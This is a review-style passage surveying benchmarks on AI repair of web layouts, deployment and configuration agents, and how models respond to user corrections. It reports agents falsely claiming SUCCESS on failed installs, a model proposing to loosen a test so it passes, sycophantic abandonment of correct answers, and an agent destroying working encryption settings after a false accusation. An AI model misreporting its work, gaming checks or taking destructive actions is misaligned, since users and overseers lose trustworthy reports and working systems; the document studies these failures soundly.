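Ten models each attempted 600 repairs. They received the code and a deliberately vague description of the problem, plus a screenshot in half of the tasks. Each model returned a patch, and Claude Opus 4.5 judged it against the known correct fix, using screenshots from before and after the patch. On a sample of repairs, Claude's scores had a correlation of 0.96 with human scores.

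Gemini 3 Pro scored highest at finding and fixing the root cause, with 54.2 out of 100. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 48.5, GPT-5.2 scored 41.2, and the best open model, from the Qwen3-VL series, scored 27.3. Each task's score is the harmonic mean of its checklist item scores, not the percentage of faults repaired, so one low item lowers it sharply. If a patch earns 10 out of 10 on one item and 0 on another, the benchmark raises the 0 to 1 and gives the task 2/(1/1 + 1/0.1), or 0.18, where an ordinary average would be 0.5.

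Of Gemini 3 Pro's errors, 49% were faults that the patch left unaddressed. For the closed models, another 8% to 12% of errors were new faults that the patch introduced. Overlapping text was among the easier problems and crowding among the hardest, perhaps because overlapping text is wrong on any page, while the right amount of space depends on what the designer wanted.

The judge scored patches and screenshots, not messages to a user, so the results don't show whether Gemini 3 Pro would have reported a fault as fixed when it had not addressed it. The models are also from 2025, and newer ones may well do better.

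### Locating the fault

In half of its errors, Gemini 3 Pro may have missed the fault, or it may have found the fault and failed to fix it. An older benchmark, *DesignBench* (Xiao, Wang and colleagues, 2025), helps somewhat to distinguish these cases. It tested nine models of the GPT-4o generation on 111 pages with display problems that human reviewers had found.

The models correctly named the type of problem 27% of the time on average, and the best, GPT-4o, did so 40% of the time. Xiao and colleagues also compared the places each model changed with the places a person had changed. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the overlap was between 0.51 and 0.68 depending on the web framework, where 1 means exactly the same places. They concluded that locating the code to change was a main bottleneck. The overlap measure is somewhat harsh because a layout fault often has several valid fixes in different places,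 but that doesn't explain the models' low accuracy in naming the type of problem.

Adding a screenshot to the code hardly improved repairs. On a ten-point scale, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's repairs scored 6.7 with the code alone and 6.9 with both, while GPT-4o's score fell slightly with the screenshot. Xiao and colleagues sensibly advise developers to tell the model where the fault is and what is wrong, but they didn't test this advice.

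In *WebGen-V Bench*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) state that modern models "can effectively correct issues once they are explicitly localized and described". They cite no source for this, and their controlled experiment tested only how well a model finds faults. They damaged web pages and had a model identify the damaged sections. They measured its performance by F1, which combines the share of reported faults that are real with the share of real faults reported, and is 1 for a perfect detector. When the model received the full HTML and one screenshot of the whole page, F1 was 0.46. When it received each section separately, with that section's screenshot and text, F1 rose to 0.78. For layout faults, F1 rose from 0.59 to 0.90.

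Their appendix contains the evidence on correction. GPT-5 criticised newly generated pages section by section, and the model that had written each page then revised it once. The table gives the average number of low scores per page before and after the revision.

| Model | Alignment | Spacing | Position of pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 6.12 → 5.80 | 5.30 → 4.91 | 1.49 → 0.72 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 3.82 → 3.80 | 3.16 → 2.98 | 1.14 → 0.84 |
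| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 3.82 → 3.63 | 3.22 → 2.88 | 1.05 → 0.94 |

GPT-5 got rid of about half of its misplaced pictures, but 95% of its low alignment scores remained, even though it was told which sections were misaligned. Some of that feedback may have been wrong, and a section could improve and still score low. Even so, these results are weak support for the phrase "effectively correct".

"Located" can refer to the symptom or the cause of a fault. A remark that the third section looks uneven locates the symptom. For the extra scrollbar, the list of measurements identified the two elements responsible, and adding one class fixed the page. A proper test would compare how many of the same faults models repair when given no location, the location of the symptom, or the location of the cause. Neither Xiao and colleagues nor Wang and colleagues ran that comparison.

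### Editing without seeing the page

Fixing one problem can also disturb a layout that was fine. In *Evaluating the Use of LLMs for Automated DOM-Level Resolution of Web Performance* (January 2026), Peters, Khatoonabadi and Shihab gave nine models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the HTML of 15 popular home pages and a list of faults from Lighthouse, Google's tool for auditing web pages. They asked the models to correct the faults, then ran Lighthouse again.

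All nine models fixed every fault in the category for accessibility and search engines, which includes missing text descriptions. They did less well on visual stability, which suffers when a page's contents jump during loading, as when a picture arrives late and pushes the text down. Lighthouse flagged such problems 15% to 38% more often after edits by five of the models, and 6% to 39% less often after edits by the other four. The majority that made layouts less stable was therefore as narrow as possible, and two of those five are the same Claude model with and without extended reasoning.

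The causes included duplicated files, deleted scripts and renamed classes. Peters and colleagues split each page into pieces that the models edited one at a time. A class name that looks unimportant in one piece may connect an element to its CSS.

In *From Blind Edits to Verified Repair*, Wanscher, Lorensen and colleagues (2026) studied blind editing of CSS. They built a browser extension that collects a page's CSS, prompts a language model on the user's computer to write extra rules to make the page more accessible, and adds those rules to the page. The model received up to about 20,000 characters of CSS and 18 goals, such as readable contrast and no sideways scrolling in a narrow window, but no picture of the page.

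They tried six open models with 7 to 14 billion parameters on 20 live sites. Ten were commercial sites with obvious violations, such as Temu and Ryanair, and ten were known for good accessibility, such as gov.uk and Wikipedia. One person counted the violations before and after each edit. StarCoder2 never produced usable CSS. The other five models had these results, with 50 trials on each group of sites:

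| Result | Accessible sites | Sites with obvious violations |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer violations | 14 | 10 |
| More violations | 14 | 6 |
| Visible change, same number of violations | 13 | 6 |
| No visible change | 9 | 28 |

Overall, 24 edits made a page better and 20 made one worse. The improvements were mostly in font size and line height, which a single broad rule can set for the whole page. Contrast is harder to fix without seeing the page, because dark grey text is easy to read on a white panel but hard to read on a black one, and nothing in the rule that sets the text colour indicates which panel the text is on.

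Wanscher and colleagues suggest that good sites suffered because they have more to break, while a blunt change to a poor site mostly affects things that were already failing. The models were also given only part of the CSS, so they couldn't check what their additions would override. This is plausible, but the difference between 14 and 6 could be due to chance (p = 0.078).

Another possible explanation for much of the extra harm on good sites is that the new rules took effect there more often. The table shows that the edits visibly changed the page in 41 trials on good sites and only 22 on poor ones. Among those trials, the edits made the page worse in 34% on good sites and 27% on poor ones, which isn't much of a difference.

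*LLM Based Web Accessibility Repair* (2026) also reports mixed results. Contrast violations on one dashboard fell from eight to four, but a page from the news site Ars Technica went from two layout violations to three. The paper attributes this to the model making local fixes without a view of the whole page's structure.

### Checking after rendering

Wanscher and colleagues tested each edit in a browser before keeping it. Their program renders the page, counts the violations, adds the model's CSS and counts again. It keeps the edit only if the total has fallen and no new type of violation has appeared. Otherwise it removes the edit and asks the model again, up to three times, with a list of the checks that failed.

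The test covered 42 pages, 30 of which contained planted violations. The checker found all 57 violations and raised no false alarms on the 12 clean pages. The program rejected all 126 attempts by a script to apply harmful CSS. When a script supplied correct fixes, the program accepted them and repaired all 30 pages.

That test did not involve a language model, so it shows that the filter works but not how often a model would produce an edit that gets through. If the small models kept proposing bad CSS, the pages would be safe but no more accessible. The program also protects only against the problems it checks for. It measures contrast and sideways overflow, for example, but doesn't check for overlapping elements, so an edit that fixed the contrast of a heading but pushed a picture over it might pass.

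*WebWorld* (2026) applies the same principle to web code in general, where most faults are visual or interactive and no test suite exists for them. A model may only propose what is wrong, and running the repaired page in a browser must confirm that the target has improved and the rest still works.

Some faults appear only when someone uses the page. In an example from the *NorthCUA Technical Report* (2026), a testing agent changed a title, saved it, reloaded the page and found the old title still there. The agent then sent screenshots and a record of its actions back to the coding agent for another attempt. *WebCoder* (2026) tests models on the 66 interactive front-end tasks of Vision2Web, a website benchmark, and scores each model separately on how well screenshots match the design and how many functional tests pass.

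A model that sees a rendered page may still misjudge it. Guo and colleagues had GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 decide whether 408 pairs of renderings were compatible. Given only the browser's data on the elements, the models had F1 scores of 0.85 and 0.86. Adding screenshots lowered the scores to 0.78 and 0.73. With screenshots, GPT-5.5 caught 89% of the failures instead of 81%, but the share of its alarms that were correct fell from 90% to 69%. Opus 4.8 got worse on both measures. A simple rule-based program that Guo and colleagues wrote for the task scored 0.90. They suspect that full-page screenshots contain too many harmless differences, which would fit Wang and colleagues' better results with one section at a time.

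Ye, Liu and colleagues combine both kinds of check in *Editable Visual Design* (September 2026). GPT-5.6 Sol writes a poster or infographic in HTML and CSS. A program then looks for overflowing elements and missing files, and a model reviews a screenshot. In one of their two detailed cases, a field guide with 120 separate layers, the review caught layout defects and the agent repaired them. In the other, a travel poster with six layers, the review found nothing to change. They report individual cases but no scores, so the success rate is unknown. Their designs also have a fixed size in pixels regardless of window size, which avoids the problem that broke most of the pages in Guo and colleagues' study.

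## Benchmarks of deployment and configuration

In *DeployBench*, Wang, Qian and colleagues (2026) recorded both whether agents completed a task and whether the agents said they had, whereas the layout benchmarks scored only the pages that models built. They gave agents research software to install on an empty machine, had each agent write down whether it had succeeded, and then ran a test the agent had never seen.

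### Fifty-one research programs

DeployBench, released in June 2026, has 51 tasks based on research software from 2008 to 2025. About half of the software is in AI, and most of the rest is in computer systems. For each task, an agent received the paper, its code and a fresh cloud machine running Ubuntu 22.04. The agent had administrator rights and a time limit of 10 to 60 minutes. The machines had no graphics drivers, even when the software needed them. Five tasks required building a modified Linux kernel. The rules forbade Docker, a tool for running programs in containers, because an agent could have used it to download a ready-made installation.

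The hidden test for each task runs a short version of an experiment from the paper, such as one round of training, and checks for the files it should produce. The researchers' setup scripts passed all 51 tests, so every task can be completed. All five models used the same agent software, OpenHands.

Of the 255 runs, 74 passed. In 102 of the 181 failures, the agent chose to stop, and in the rest it ran out of time or steps. The instructions required the agent to write a status of SUCCESS, PARTIAL or FAILED to a file at the end. In the 102 failures where it chose to stop, the agent wrote SUCCESS in 60 and PARTIAL in 32.

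### What a success report was worth

Agents ended 59 of the 74 passing runs themselves, while the other 15 hit a limit even though the software already worked. One of the 59 reported only partial success, so at most 58 reports of SUCCESS were right. Another 60 were wrong, which means a report of SUCCESS was right at most 49% of the time.

| Model | Tasks passed | Agent stopped, test passed | Agent reported success, test failed | Success reports that were right, at most |
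|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 51.0% | 19 | 12 | 61% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 47.1% | 20 | 5 | 80% |
| Gemini-3.1-Pro | 27.5% | 13 | 15 | 46% |
| Grok-4.20 | 11.8% | 4 | 11 | 27% |
| GPT-5.4-Mini | 7.8% | 3 | 17 | 15% |
| All | 29.0% | 59 | 60 | 49% |

When an agent stopped, the software worked 37% of the time. A report of SUCCESS raised that likelihood by at most 12 percentage points. It added practically nothing for the three strongest models, GPT-5.3-Codex, DeepSeek and Gemini, because they reported success whenever they stopped too early.

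PARTIAL was much more informative, since 32 of the 33 runs with that status failed. Wang and colleagues count those 32 as mismatches between the report and the test. That seems harsh, because an agent that reports partial success has warned the user that something is missing.

DeepSeek passed slightly fewer tasks than GPT-5.3-Codex, but its reports of success were more reliable, mainly because it tended to keep working until it ran out of time. With so few runs, the difference between 80% and 61% could be due to chance.

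### A test of the wrong thing

One of GPT-5.3-Codex's false successes involved AdaLoRA, a method for adapting a language model to a new task by training relatively few extra parameters. The agent read the paper, then installed the machine-learning library PyTorch and the project's own package, loralib. It wrote a small program that used loralib on a toy model. The program ran, so the agent wrote SUCCESS and stopped.

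The hidden test ran the project's training script on a real language model. It crashed because the huggingface_hub library, which the toy model had never needed, was missing. The error is as obvious as "command not found", but it appears only when someone runs the script on a real model.

DeployBench's instructions were partly to blame. Agents were to run "a simple smoke test", a quick check that something works at all, and not the full experiments, and the agent did that. But it also had to get the environment ready for experiments the user would run later, and a test with a toy model couldn't show that the environment was ready. A stricter definition of SUCCESS might have prevented many of the 60 false reports, but DeployBench used only one set of instructions, so it couldn't test this.

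By the paper's count, agents ran a meaningful check before stopping in 86 of the 102 failures. In the other 16, they only did something shallow, such as importing a library or running a toy example. The distinction isn't sharp, since the 86 include the AdaLoRA failure, where the agent's test used a toy model.

GPT-5.4-Mini gave a more candid report on SILT, a data-storage system from 2011 whose code no longer compiled against modern libraries. The agent fixed the simpler incompatibilities, couldn't fix a deeper one, and reported PARTIAL. GPT-5.3-Codex got SILT working with a new 52-line compatibility file and changes to eight existing files. Perhaps agents report failure fairly well when the compiler prints an error but badly when their own test passes. Two cases aren't enough to establish this, but it would explain why a stronger agent can give a more misleading report.

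### After a command fails

DeployBench also recorded what agents did after 2,809 shell commands that failed or timed out. Agents read logs and files or changed the command 53% of the time in passing runs and 36% in failing runs. They got stuck waiting or retrying 41% of the time in passing runs and 57% in failing runs.

Much of the gap between passing and failing runs may come from differences between models rather than from reading the error message. Gemini-3.1-Pro accounts for 1,748 of these commands and about 85% of the waiting and retrying. Many were slow commands that the tool had stopped waiting for. Gemini set its own time limit on only 2% of its commands, while GPT-5.3-Codex set one on all of them. GPT-5.4-Mini and DeepSeek read logs or files after nearly the same share of their failed commands (46% for GPT-5.4-Mini), but GPT-5.4-Mini passed 4 tasks and DeepSeek passed 24.

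In *Process-Level Trajectory Evaluation for Environment Configuration in Software Engineering Agents*, Kuang, Li and colleagues (2025) planted mistakes in the installation instructions of real projects. One set of instructions listed Python 3.6 as sufficient when the project needed 3.8. Agents could often locate the mistakes but struggled to produce working fixes.

In the layout benchmark *DesignBench*, by contrast, locating the code to change was a main bottleneck. This may be because a failed command usually prints an error message that points near the fault, while a layout error produces no message. The planted mistakes also illustrate that pointing a model to the documentation helps only if the documentation is correct.

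### Rebuilding the system from its files

A service may work only because the agent started it by hand. *FDE-Bench* (Ding, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) guards against this by deleting the running system when the agent submits its work, then rebuilding it from the configuration files alone. An answer that starts nginx without enabling it at boot would fail this kind of check.

The benchmark, from September 2026, has 136 tasks in which the agent writes or repairs an application's configuration without changing the application itself. The agent may have to package one program as a Docker container, connect several containers, or run them under Kubernetes, which keeps containers running across a group of machines. In one task, a parts inventory application needs a database, a published port and a monitoring service. The application's health-check address must return "ready" only while the application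 can reach the database.

Hidden checks then test whether the system builds, starts and stays up, behaves correctly, and meets other requirements such as keeping passwords out of plain text. The shares of sound submissions below combine the paper's pass rates with its records of how each run ended.

| Model | Tasks passed | Runs the agent submitted | Submissions that passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3.6-Flash | 75.0% | 94 | 80% |
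| Claude-Sonnet-5 | 72.8% | 112 | 75% |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 69.9% | 133 | 70% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 69.9% | 82 | 78% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 66.2% | 89 | 72% |
| GPT-5.6-Luna | 63.2% | 134 | 64% |
| Gemini-3.5-Flash-Lite | 52.9% | 75 | 67% |

Overall, 203 of the 719 submissions (28%) failed. Submitting work is weaker evidence that an agent misjudged it than writing SUCCESS, because an agent might submit work it doubts. But only 24 of the 203 failed to build. In 113 cases the system started and kept running but misbehaved or broke a requirement, so an agent that checked only whether its containers were running would have seen nothing wrong.

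Agents also made the opposite mistake. Another 226 runs hit a limit on steps or time, and in 123 of them the agent was still changing or testing a configuration that already passed every check.

Models did better at repairing a broken configuration than at writing a new one, passing 82% of the repair tasks on average and 51% of the others. The two groups contain different tasks, so this doesn't prove that repair is easier, but a broken configuration gives the agent most of what the finished one needs.

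To see whether an agent could cheat, the researchers submitted a health check that tests nothing. It passed the readiness stage but failed the later checks. An agent that writes its own health check can fool itself in the same way, as the AdaLoRA agent did with its toy model.

Claude-Sonnet-5 and Claude-Opus-5 both failed one task because its instructions left out a step in which the grader would download the finished container image. Claude-Opus-5 passed the other 11 of the 12 tasks in an initial trial in July 2026. A junior engineer directing Claude-Sonnet-5 through Claude Code completed 23 of 25 tasks, compared with 18 for the model alone. Only one engineer was tested, and Claude Code had more features than the agent software used for the model alone, so it isn't clear how much of the improvement came from human judgement.

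### Checks along the way

A step can succeed and still break the installation. *HerAgent* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent setting up DataHub, a data catalogue with a web interface. The agent installed, without error, version 17 of Node, which runs JavaScript outside the browser. But that version included a newer cryptography library that had dropped a function DataHub's interface needed. The failure appeared seven steps later, when the agent tested the interface.

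HerAgent is a program that manages a model's work to catch such mistakes. It divides an installation into blocks, such as system packages or a programming language, and the model writes a check for each one. When a block passes its check, HerAgent saves a copy of the container. If a later failure was caused by the Node block, HerAgent can return to the copy made before that block instead of patching the symptom or starting over. At the end, it reruns every block in a clean container and accepts the installation only if all the checks pass again.

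With GPT-5.4, HerAgent's success rates on four installation benchmarks ranged from 80.0% to 94.0%. On 54 tasks from one of them, SetupBench, it scored 90.7%. But a task counted as solved if any of three attempts passed. Individually, the three rounds scored 68.5%, 75.9% and 74.1%, which is closer to what a user with one attempt would get. Someone who ran it three times would need an outside test to know which attempt to keep.

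Of the same 54 tasks, HerAgent passed its own final checks on 52 and the benchmark's test on 49, so its approval was wrong for 3 of the 52. Its approvals were far more reliable than the success reports in DeployBench, though the tasks differ. Counting the best of three attempts also hides some false approvals, on tasks where another attempt passed.

Li and colleagues removed parts of HerAgent's design to see which ones mattered, keeping the model and tasks the same. When they split the installation into eight arbitrary chunks instead of meaningful blocks, 37 tasks passed HerAgent's own checks but only 26 passed the outside test, so 30% of its approvals were wrong. When HerAgent repaired the live container without copying the repairs into its script, 36 tasks worked at first but only 20 worked again from a clean start. The reliability of an agent's approval evidently depends on the program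 around the model as well as the model itself.

### The same request on three distributions

None of these benchmarks tests whether a model can give the right command for a different distribution. *Towards Formal Verification of LLM-Generated Code from Natural Language Prompts* (Councilman, Fu and colleagues, July 2025) tested this with Ansible, which configures remote machines from a file called a playbook. A playbook lists tasks that call ready-made modules, such as `apt` to install a package or `service` to start a service.

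Six models each wrote ten playbooks for each of 21 requests, 1,260 in all. The researchers ran them on Debian, Ubuntu and Red Hat Enterprise Linux, or on the systems named in the request, and counted a playbook as correct only if it passed every test on every system. Of the 1,260, 334 were correct, or 27%. GPT-4.0 got 108 of its 210 right. The other five were open models with at most 15 billion parameters, and all six are old, so these rates are weak evidence about the models in use in December 2026.

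All 60 playbooks for the request "For Debian and RedHat based systems, install numpy" failed. On Debian, the playbook has to install numpy, a Python library for numerical work, using `apt` and the package name `python3-numpy`. On Red Hat, it can use either `dnf` or Python's own installer, `pip`. Some playbooks used `apt` on both systems. Others used `pip` on both, which Debian doesn't allow for a system-wide installation, or used the wrong package name on Debian.

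Across the three requests that named both a Red Hat system and a Debian or Ubuntu one, 1 of 180 playbooks was correct, compared with 18 of 120 for the two requests that named a single system. Defaulting to the most common platform, which may be why one model recommended `apt` on a Fedora laptop, does not easily explain these failures, because the requests named both platforms. The difficulty may be in producing two different answers at once, but two of the three requests also involved several steps, so the comparison is rough.

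Another request was to copy a file from one path to another. The researchers meant a copy within the remote machine, but the models copied the file from the machine running Ansible, and none of the 60 playbooks counted as correct. The request was ambiguous, and the models' reading of it was defensible. A careful assistant would have asked which machine the file was on, but the prompt required a reply containing only a playbook.

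At least 226 of the incorrect playbooks ran to the end without an error. For example, some that set an environment variable called `key` searched for a line starting with `key` instead of `key=`, so they could overwrite a different variable called `keys`.

The researchers built a checker called Astrogator to catch such errors without running the code. It starts from the user's request, such as "install numpy", in a restricted form of English with exact meanings. A hand-built list supplies the right package name for each system. The checker then works out what the playbook would change on a machine, including which files, users and packages would exist afterwards, and compares that with the request.

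Astrogator accepted 277 of the 334 correct playbooks and rejected 856 of the 926 incorrect ones. Of the playbooks it accepted, 80% were correct, compared with 27% of all the playbooks. Most of its wrong acceptances depended on an assumption that it reports, such as the existence of a certain user account. The researchers wrote the restricted-English requests themselves, so nobody yet knows whether ordinary users would notice if a model mistranslated their request.

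### No test of the init system

Debian, Ubuntu and Red Hat Enterprise Linux all use systemd by default, so even the Ansible study didn't vary the init system. Ansible's `service` module also detects the machine's service manager, so the model doesn't have to choose between `systemctl` and `rc-service`. *OS-Bench* compares Linux with Windows. DeployBench used real machines with systemd, but only one version of Ubuntu, and it mostly tested programs that run once and exit.

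The remaining benchmarks mostly use containers, which usually have no init system. HerAgent started every installation from an Ubuntu 24.04 container. In FDE-Bench, Docker or Kubernetes handles restarts. AgentBench, an older benchmark that *UProp* (2025) describes, also runs its operating-system tasks in Ubuntu containers. SetupBench comes closest to an administrator's work with services, but only 8 of its 93 tasks involve setting up background services, and HerAgent's 54 tasks left those out.

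Terminal-Bench also gives each task its own Docker container, according to *Scaling LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Systems* (2026). The best models now complete most of the tasks in version 2.1, the version on which agents had forecast their own success. Claude Opus 5.5 led Vals AI's *Terminal-Bench 2.1* (2026) on 1 October with 87.6%, and Artificial Analysis' *Terminal-Bench 2.1* puts Claude Fable 5.1 at 91.4%. Faulty tasks caused some earlier failures. Version 2.1 repaired 28 of the 89 tasks, including some whose instructions didn't match their tests, according to Snorkel AI's *Terminal-Bench 2.1*.

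The harder version of Terminal-Bench, 3.0, has 74 tasks. In Terminal-Bench's results for the first release of 3.0, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 34.4% and Claude Fable 5 scored 33.8%. Those results don't include GPT-6 Astra or the later versions of Fable. Neither benchmark version's scores show whether a model would choose the right service command on Alpine.

No published benchmark appears to vary the init system while keeping the request the same. A researcher could ask an agent to make nginx start at boot on Debian, Alpine, Void Linux and FreeBSD, then save the agent's completion reports, restart each machine and try to load the website.

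## Experiments and session records on correction

A user who objects to an answer can give the assistant three kinds of feedback. Bare pushback, such as "are you sure?", contains no information about the problem. A specific correction provides some, such as that the machine runs OpenRC and has no `systemctl`. A machine result is computer output, such as an error message, a failed test or a measurement of a page. These kinds can mix, as when a user reports a gap under the header. That report describes the rendered page, so it is closer to a machine result than to bare pushback.

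If the assistant changes its diagnosis after a correction or a machine result, it may simply be using the new information. If it changes its diagnosis after the user pushes back without giving new information, it may have found a mistake on a second look or it may be giving in to the user, and a single conversation rarely shows which.

### What a concession is worth

An experiment on correction has to report both the repair rate (the share of wrong first answers that the model replaces with right ones) and the abandonment rate (the share of right first answers that it gives up). A high repair rate means little on its own, because a model that changed every answer would also repair some.

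Suppose that 30 of a model's 100 first answers are wrong. The user replies "are you sure?" to all of them, and the model concedes on 80% of the wrong answers and 40% of the right ones. (These figures are invented.)

| First answer | Model concedes | Model stands by it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | 24 | 6 | 30 |
| Right | 28 | 42 | 70 |
| Total | 52 | 48 | 100 |

Before the question, an answer had a 30% chance of being wrong. After a concession, the chance was 24/52, or about 46%, so an answer the model had taken back was still slightly more likely to be right than wrong. A refusal to concede is more informative, since only 6 of the 48 answers the model stood by (12.5%) were wrong.

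A model can also concede without finding the right fix. If it replaces every answer it concedes and corrects half of the 24 wrong ones, it ends with 54 right answers instead of 70. Even if it corrected all 24, it would end with only 66.

*Room to Reconsider* (Lee, 2026) gives a general formula for the change in accuracy after pushback, (1 − a)c − ak, where a is the share of first answers that are right, c is the share of wrong answers the model repairs, and k is the share of right answers it abandons. Accuracy therefore rises only if a is below c/(c + k). In the example where the model repairs 12 of its 30 wrong answers, c and k are both 0.4, so pushback would help only if fewer than half of the model's first answers were right.

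### Second looks without new information

When a user pushes back without giving a reason, small models abandon right answers at a higher rate than they repair wrong ones. *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs* (2026) reports that a Qwen model and a Llama model abandoned 42% and 43% of their right answers and repaired only 12.5% and 14% of their wrong ones. The gap is smaller in larger models. In *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing* (2026), a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters abandoned right answers at 3.9 times the rate it repaired wrong ones, but the two rates were about equal in models with 7 to 8 billion parameters.

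Lee found that the length of the reply matters as well. The user's message was "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", and the model could then write a reply of limited length before committing to a final answer. These are the results on multiple-choice exam questions:

| Model | Longest reply allowed | Wrong answers repaired | Right answers abandoned | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
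| Qwen3-4B | 96 tokens | 12.3% | 8.4% | −1.3 points |
| Qwen3-4B | 1,024 tokens | 43.2% | 13.6% | +5.7 points |
| Qwen3-8B | 96 tokens | 21.8% | 13.0% | −2.6 points |
| Qwen3-8B | 1,024 tokens | 43.1% | 12.6% | +3.8 points |

Both models improved after a challenge that contained no new information, when they had room to work through the question again. But a 43% repair rate is less impressive on four-option questions than it would be on code. A model that dropped its wrong option and picked another at random would be right a third of the time, while a broken layout has far more than three other candidate fixes.

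Lee also shows why users shouldn't take a model's apology as a sign that it has changed its answer. OLMo-2 7B opened 80% of its replies with a concession, such as "You're right", but abandoned only 19.7% of its correct answers.

Larger models change their right answers less often, at least after a single challenge. In *Talking to a Know-It-All GPT or a Second-Guesser Claude?* (2026), Claude kept about 98% of its right answers to answerable questions and GPT about 99%. Claude corrected 12% to 24% of its wrong answers, depending on how the user phrased the challenge, and replaced another 20% to 29% with a different wrong answer. Repeated challenges can still make a model give up a right answer. *Consistency of Large Reasoning Models Under Multi-Turn Attacks* (2026) tested models over eight rounds of challenges. Claude 4.5 gave up a right answer at some point in 347 of 664 conversations, though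 it often returned to it later. GPT-OSS gave one up in 30 of 621.

*Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (Huang and Zhang, 2026) came closest to separating rechecking an answer from giving in to pushback. Huang and Zhang asked models whether a number in a short program would pass a threshold after a given number of rounds. They then replayed each conversation with and without a line of pushback, because models change some answers when simply asked again. Without pushback, Claude Sonnet 4.6 showed its calculations in 15% of its second replies. Under most of the politely worded challenges, it showed them in 70% to 91%, and at least 84% of those replies reached the correct answer. It was far more likely to give up a wrong answer than a right one.

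Claude Haiku 4.5, by contrast, abandoned a correct answer in one exchange. It had traced 54 rounds and answered correctly, but when the user asserted the opposite answer, it announced a recalculation, showed none and gave a new, wrong value. As with Claude's retraction of its colour description for Summers, the wording of such a reply doesn't settle which kind of revision it is, and work that the user can follow is better evidence.

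Models can also review their answers without being challenged. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) reviews work from 2023 which found that reliable outside feedback helped, but that models asked to correct their own reasoning often failed and sometimes did worse. This is no longer true of every model. *AstroAlertBench* (2026) gave models a second pass at classifying astronomical images. Claude Opus 4.7 corrected many of its errors and changed no right answers to wrong ones. GPT-5.4 without extended reasoning got 30% of its right answers wrong on the second pass and gained less than 3 points overall, although it discussed its earlier answer more than any other model. The sample was probably small, and nobody seems to have repeated the comparison on code.

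### Telling the model what is wrong

Asking a model again can't supply a fact it doesn't have. In *Not One Belief*, Tran (2026) tested Qwen2.5-7B on 81 trivia questions it had already answered wrongly twice. Asking again up to the fifth turn corrected two of the answers, and starting a new chat corrected none. Stating the right answer corrected 75% to 95%, depending on the phrasing. A retrieved sentence corrected 67% to 76% of such errors when it contained the answer, and at most 12% when it didn't. If this carries over to system administration, pasting in a manual page should help when the page lists the option in question and do little otherwise.

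A user may be able to describe a fault without knowing how to fix it. *Obey, Diverge, Collapse* (Jaiswal, Divy and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on 538 faulty Python programs. All five, including GPT-5.3 Codex and Claude Sonnet 4.6, repaired more programs when given a correct description of the fault than when they had to find it themselves.

The three open models did worse with a plausible description that pointed to the wrong place than with no description at all. When Jaiswal and colleagues asked them separately whether the wrong description identified the fault, they mostly answered no, but they often followed it anyway when asked for a repair. They may partly have been following the prompt, since someone who supplies a diagnosis appears to want it acted on. Either way, a user who presents a guess as fact, such as "the sidebar is too wide", can lead the model to change the wrong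 rule.

Agents can do more damage because they act on the complaint. In *You're Right, Let Me Fix It*, Mao, Qian and colleagues (2026) put 14 models in Claude Code, gave them correct, finished work, and then falsely blamed that work for a later problem. The project files contained evidence supporting the work, but the agent couldn't access the facts that would have settled the matter. The best response was to leave the work alone and ask for those facts.

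In one task, a manager blamed a web server's certificate setting for a mismatch. GPT-5.6-Sol wrote that no replacement certificate existed and that removing the setting would disable encrypted connections, but removed it anyway, which took the encrypted site offline. Three other models kept the setting and asked the certificate provider to check. Across all tasks, Claude Sonnet 5 damaged correct work in 12.5% of runs, Claude Opus 5 in 19.7%, GPT-5.6-Sol in 48.2% and MiniMax-M2.7 in 60.1%.

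Mao and colleagues instructed two models to demand new, checkable evidence before undoing verified work, which cut the share of damaging runs from 41.9% to 13.2%. Every accusation in the benchmark was false, so it measures only how often models abandon correct work. The same instruction might make an agent reject a user who is right. Lee found this trade-off when adjusting Qwen3-4B's internal activations to make it less likely to back down. The abandonment rate fell from 6.1% to zero, but the repair rate also fell, from 13.8% to 1.5%.

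Some agents ignore corrections. *Wink* (2026) describes a system that sends corrective instructions to agents that go astray. In a small hand-labelled sample of runs that never recovered, 37% of the agents had ignored the instructions.

### Repair from test results

*EvidenT* (2026) tests a job close to system administration, repairing software packages that fail to build. After each attempt, a build service rebuilds the package and returns the log. GPT-5-mini repaired 28.8% of the packages in one round, 43.4% within two and 53.9% within three. First-round successes typically came when the failure could be traced from the log to one specific file or build instruction.

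The improvement could come from the information in the logs or from the extra attempts. *Try Again, Don't Look Back* (2026) separated the two effects in code models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters. The models either saw their failed program with the test results, saw it with an uninformative message, or started afresh. The test results didn't help measurably more than the uninformative message. The two smaller models scored 6 to 7 points higher when they started afresh than when they saw the failed program with that message. These models are tiny by the standards of late 2026, and a build log with the name of a missing library is probably more useful to GPT-5-mini. Still, a rising success rate over several rounds isn't enough to show that a model learned from its errors.

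Jaiswal and colleagues gave models up to five passes, each with a failing test, on programs the models had not repaired unaided. The models fixed most of the programs they eventually repaired within two passes, then kept making similar edits in the same places. Programs that remain broken after several attempts are likely to be harder for that model, though Jaiswal and colleagues deny that the remaining programs were harder.

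*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* points out that a failing test may expose a symptom without identifying its cause. *Power and delusion of AI*, a post on the Python discussion forum, describes such a case. A developer asked an AI model about failures in the tests for tkinter, Python's toolkit for windows and buttons. Without being pushed, the model ran the tests several times, asked the developer to install a simulated display, and discovered that one test's result depended on the screen's pixel density. But it then proposed loosening the test, for example by accepting any result that wasn't empty.

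The test was meant to click on a tab and check that the matching panel opened. After earlier edits, the click no longer did anything, but the test still passed because the right panel was already open. The developer explained this and told the model to select another tab first, then click on a point inside the target tab. The model wrote the code and, after further instructions, found and fixed similar tests, some of which failed at pixel densities nobody had tried.

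The model's first proposal would have removed the visible failure but left the fault in place, much like hiding the overflow to get rid of Summers's scrollbar. The specific correction was more useful here than the test result, and the model could reuse it, though the developer still had to know what the test was for.

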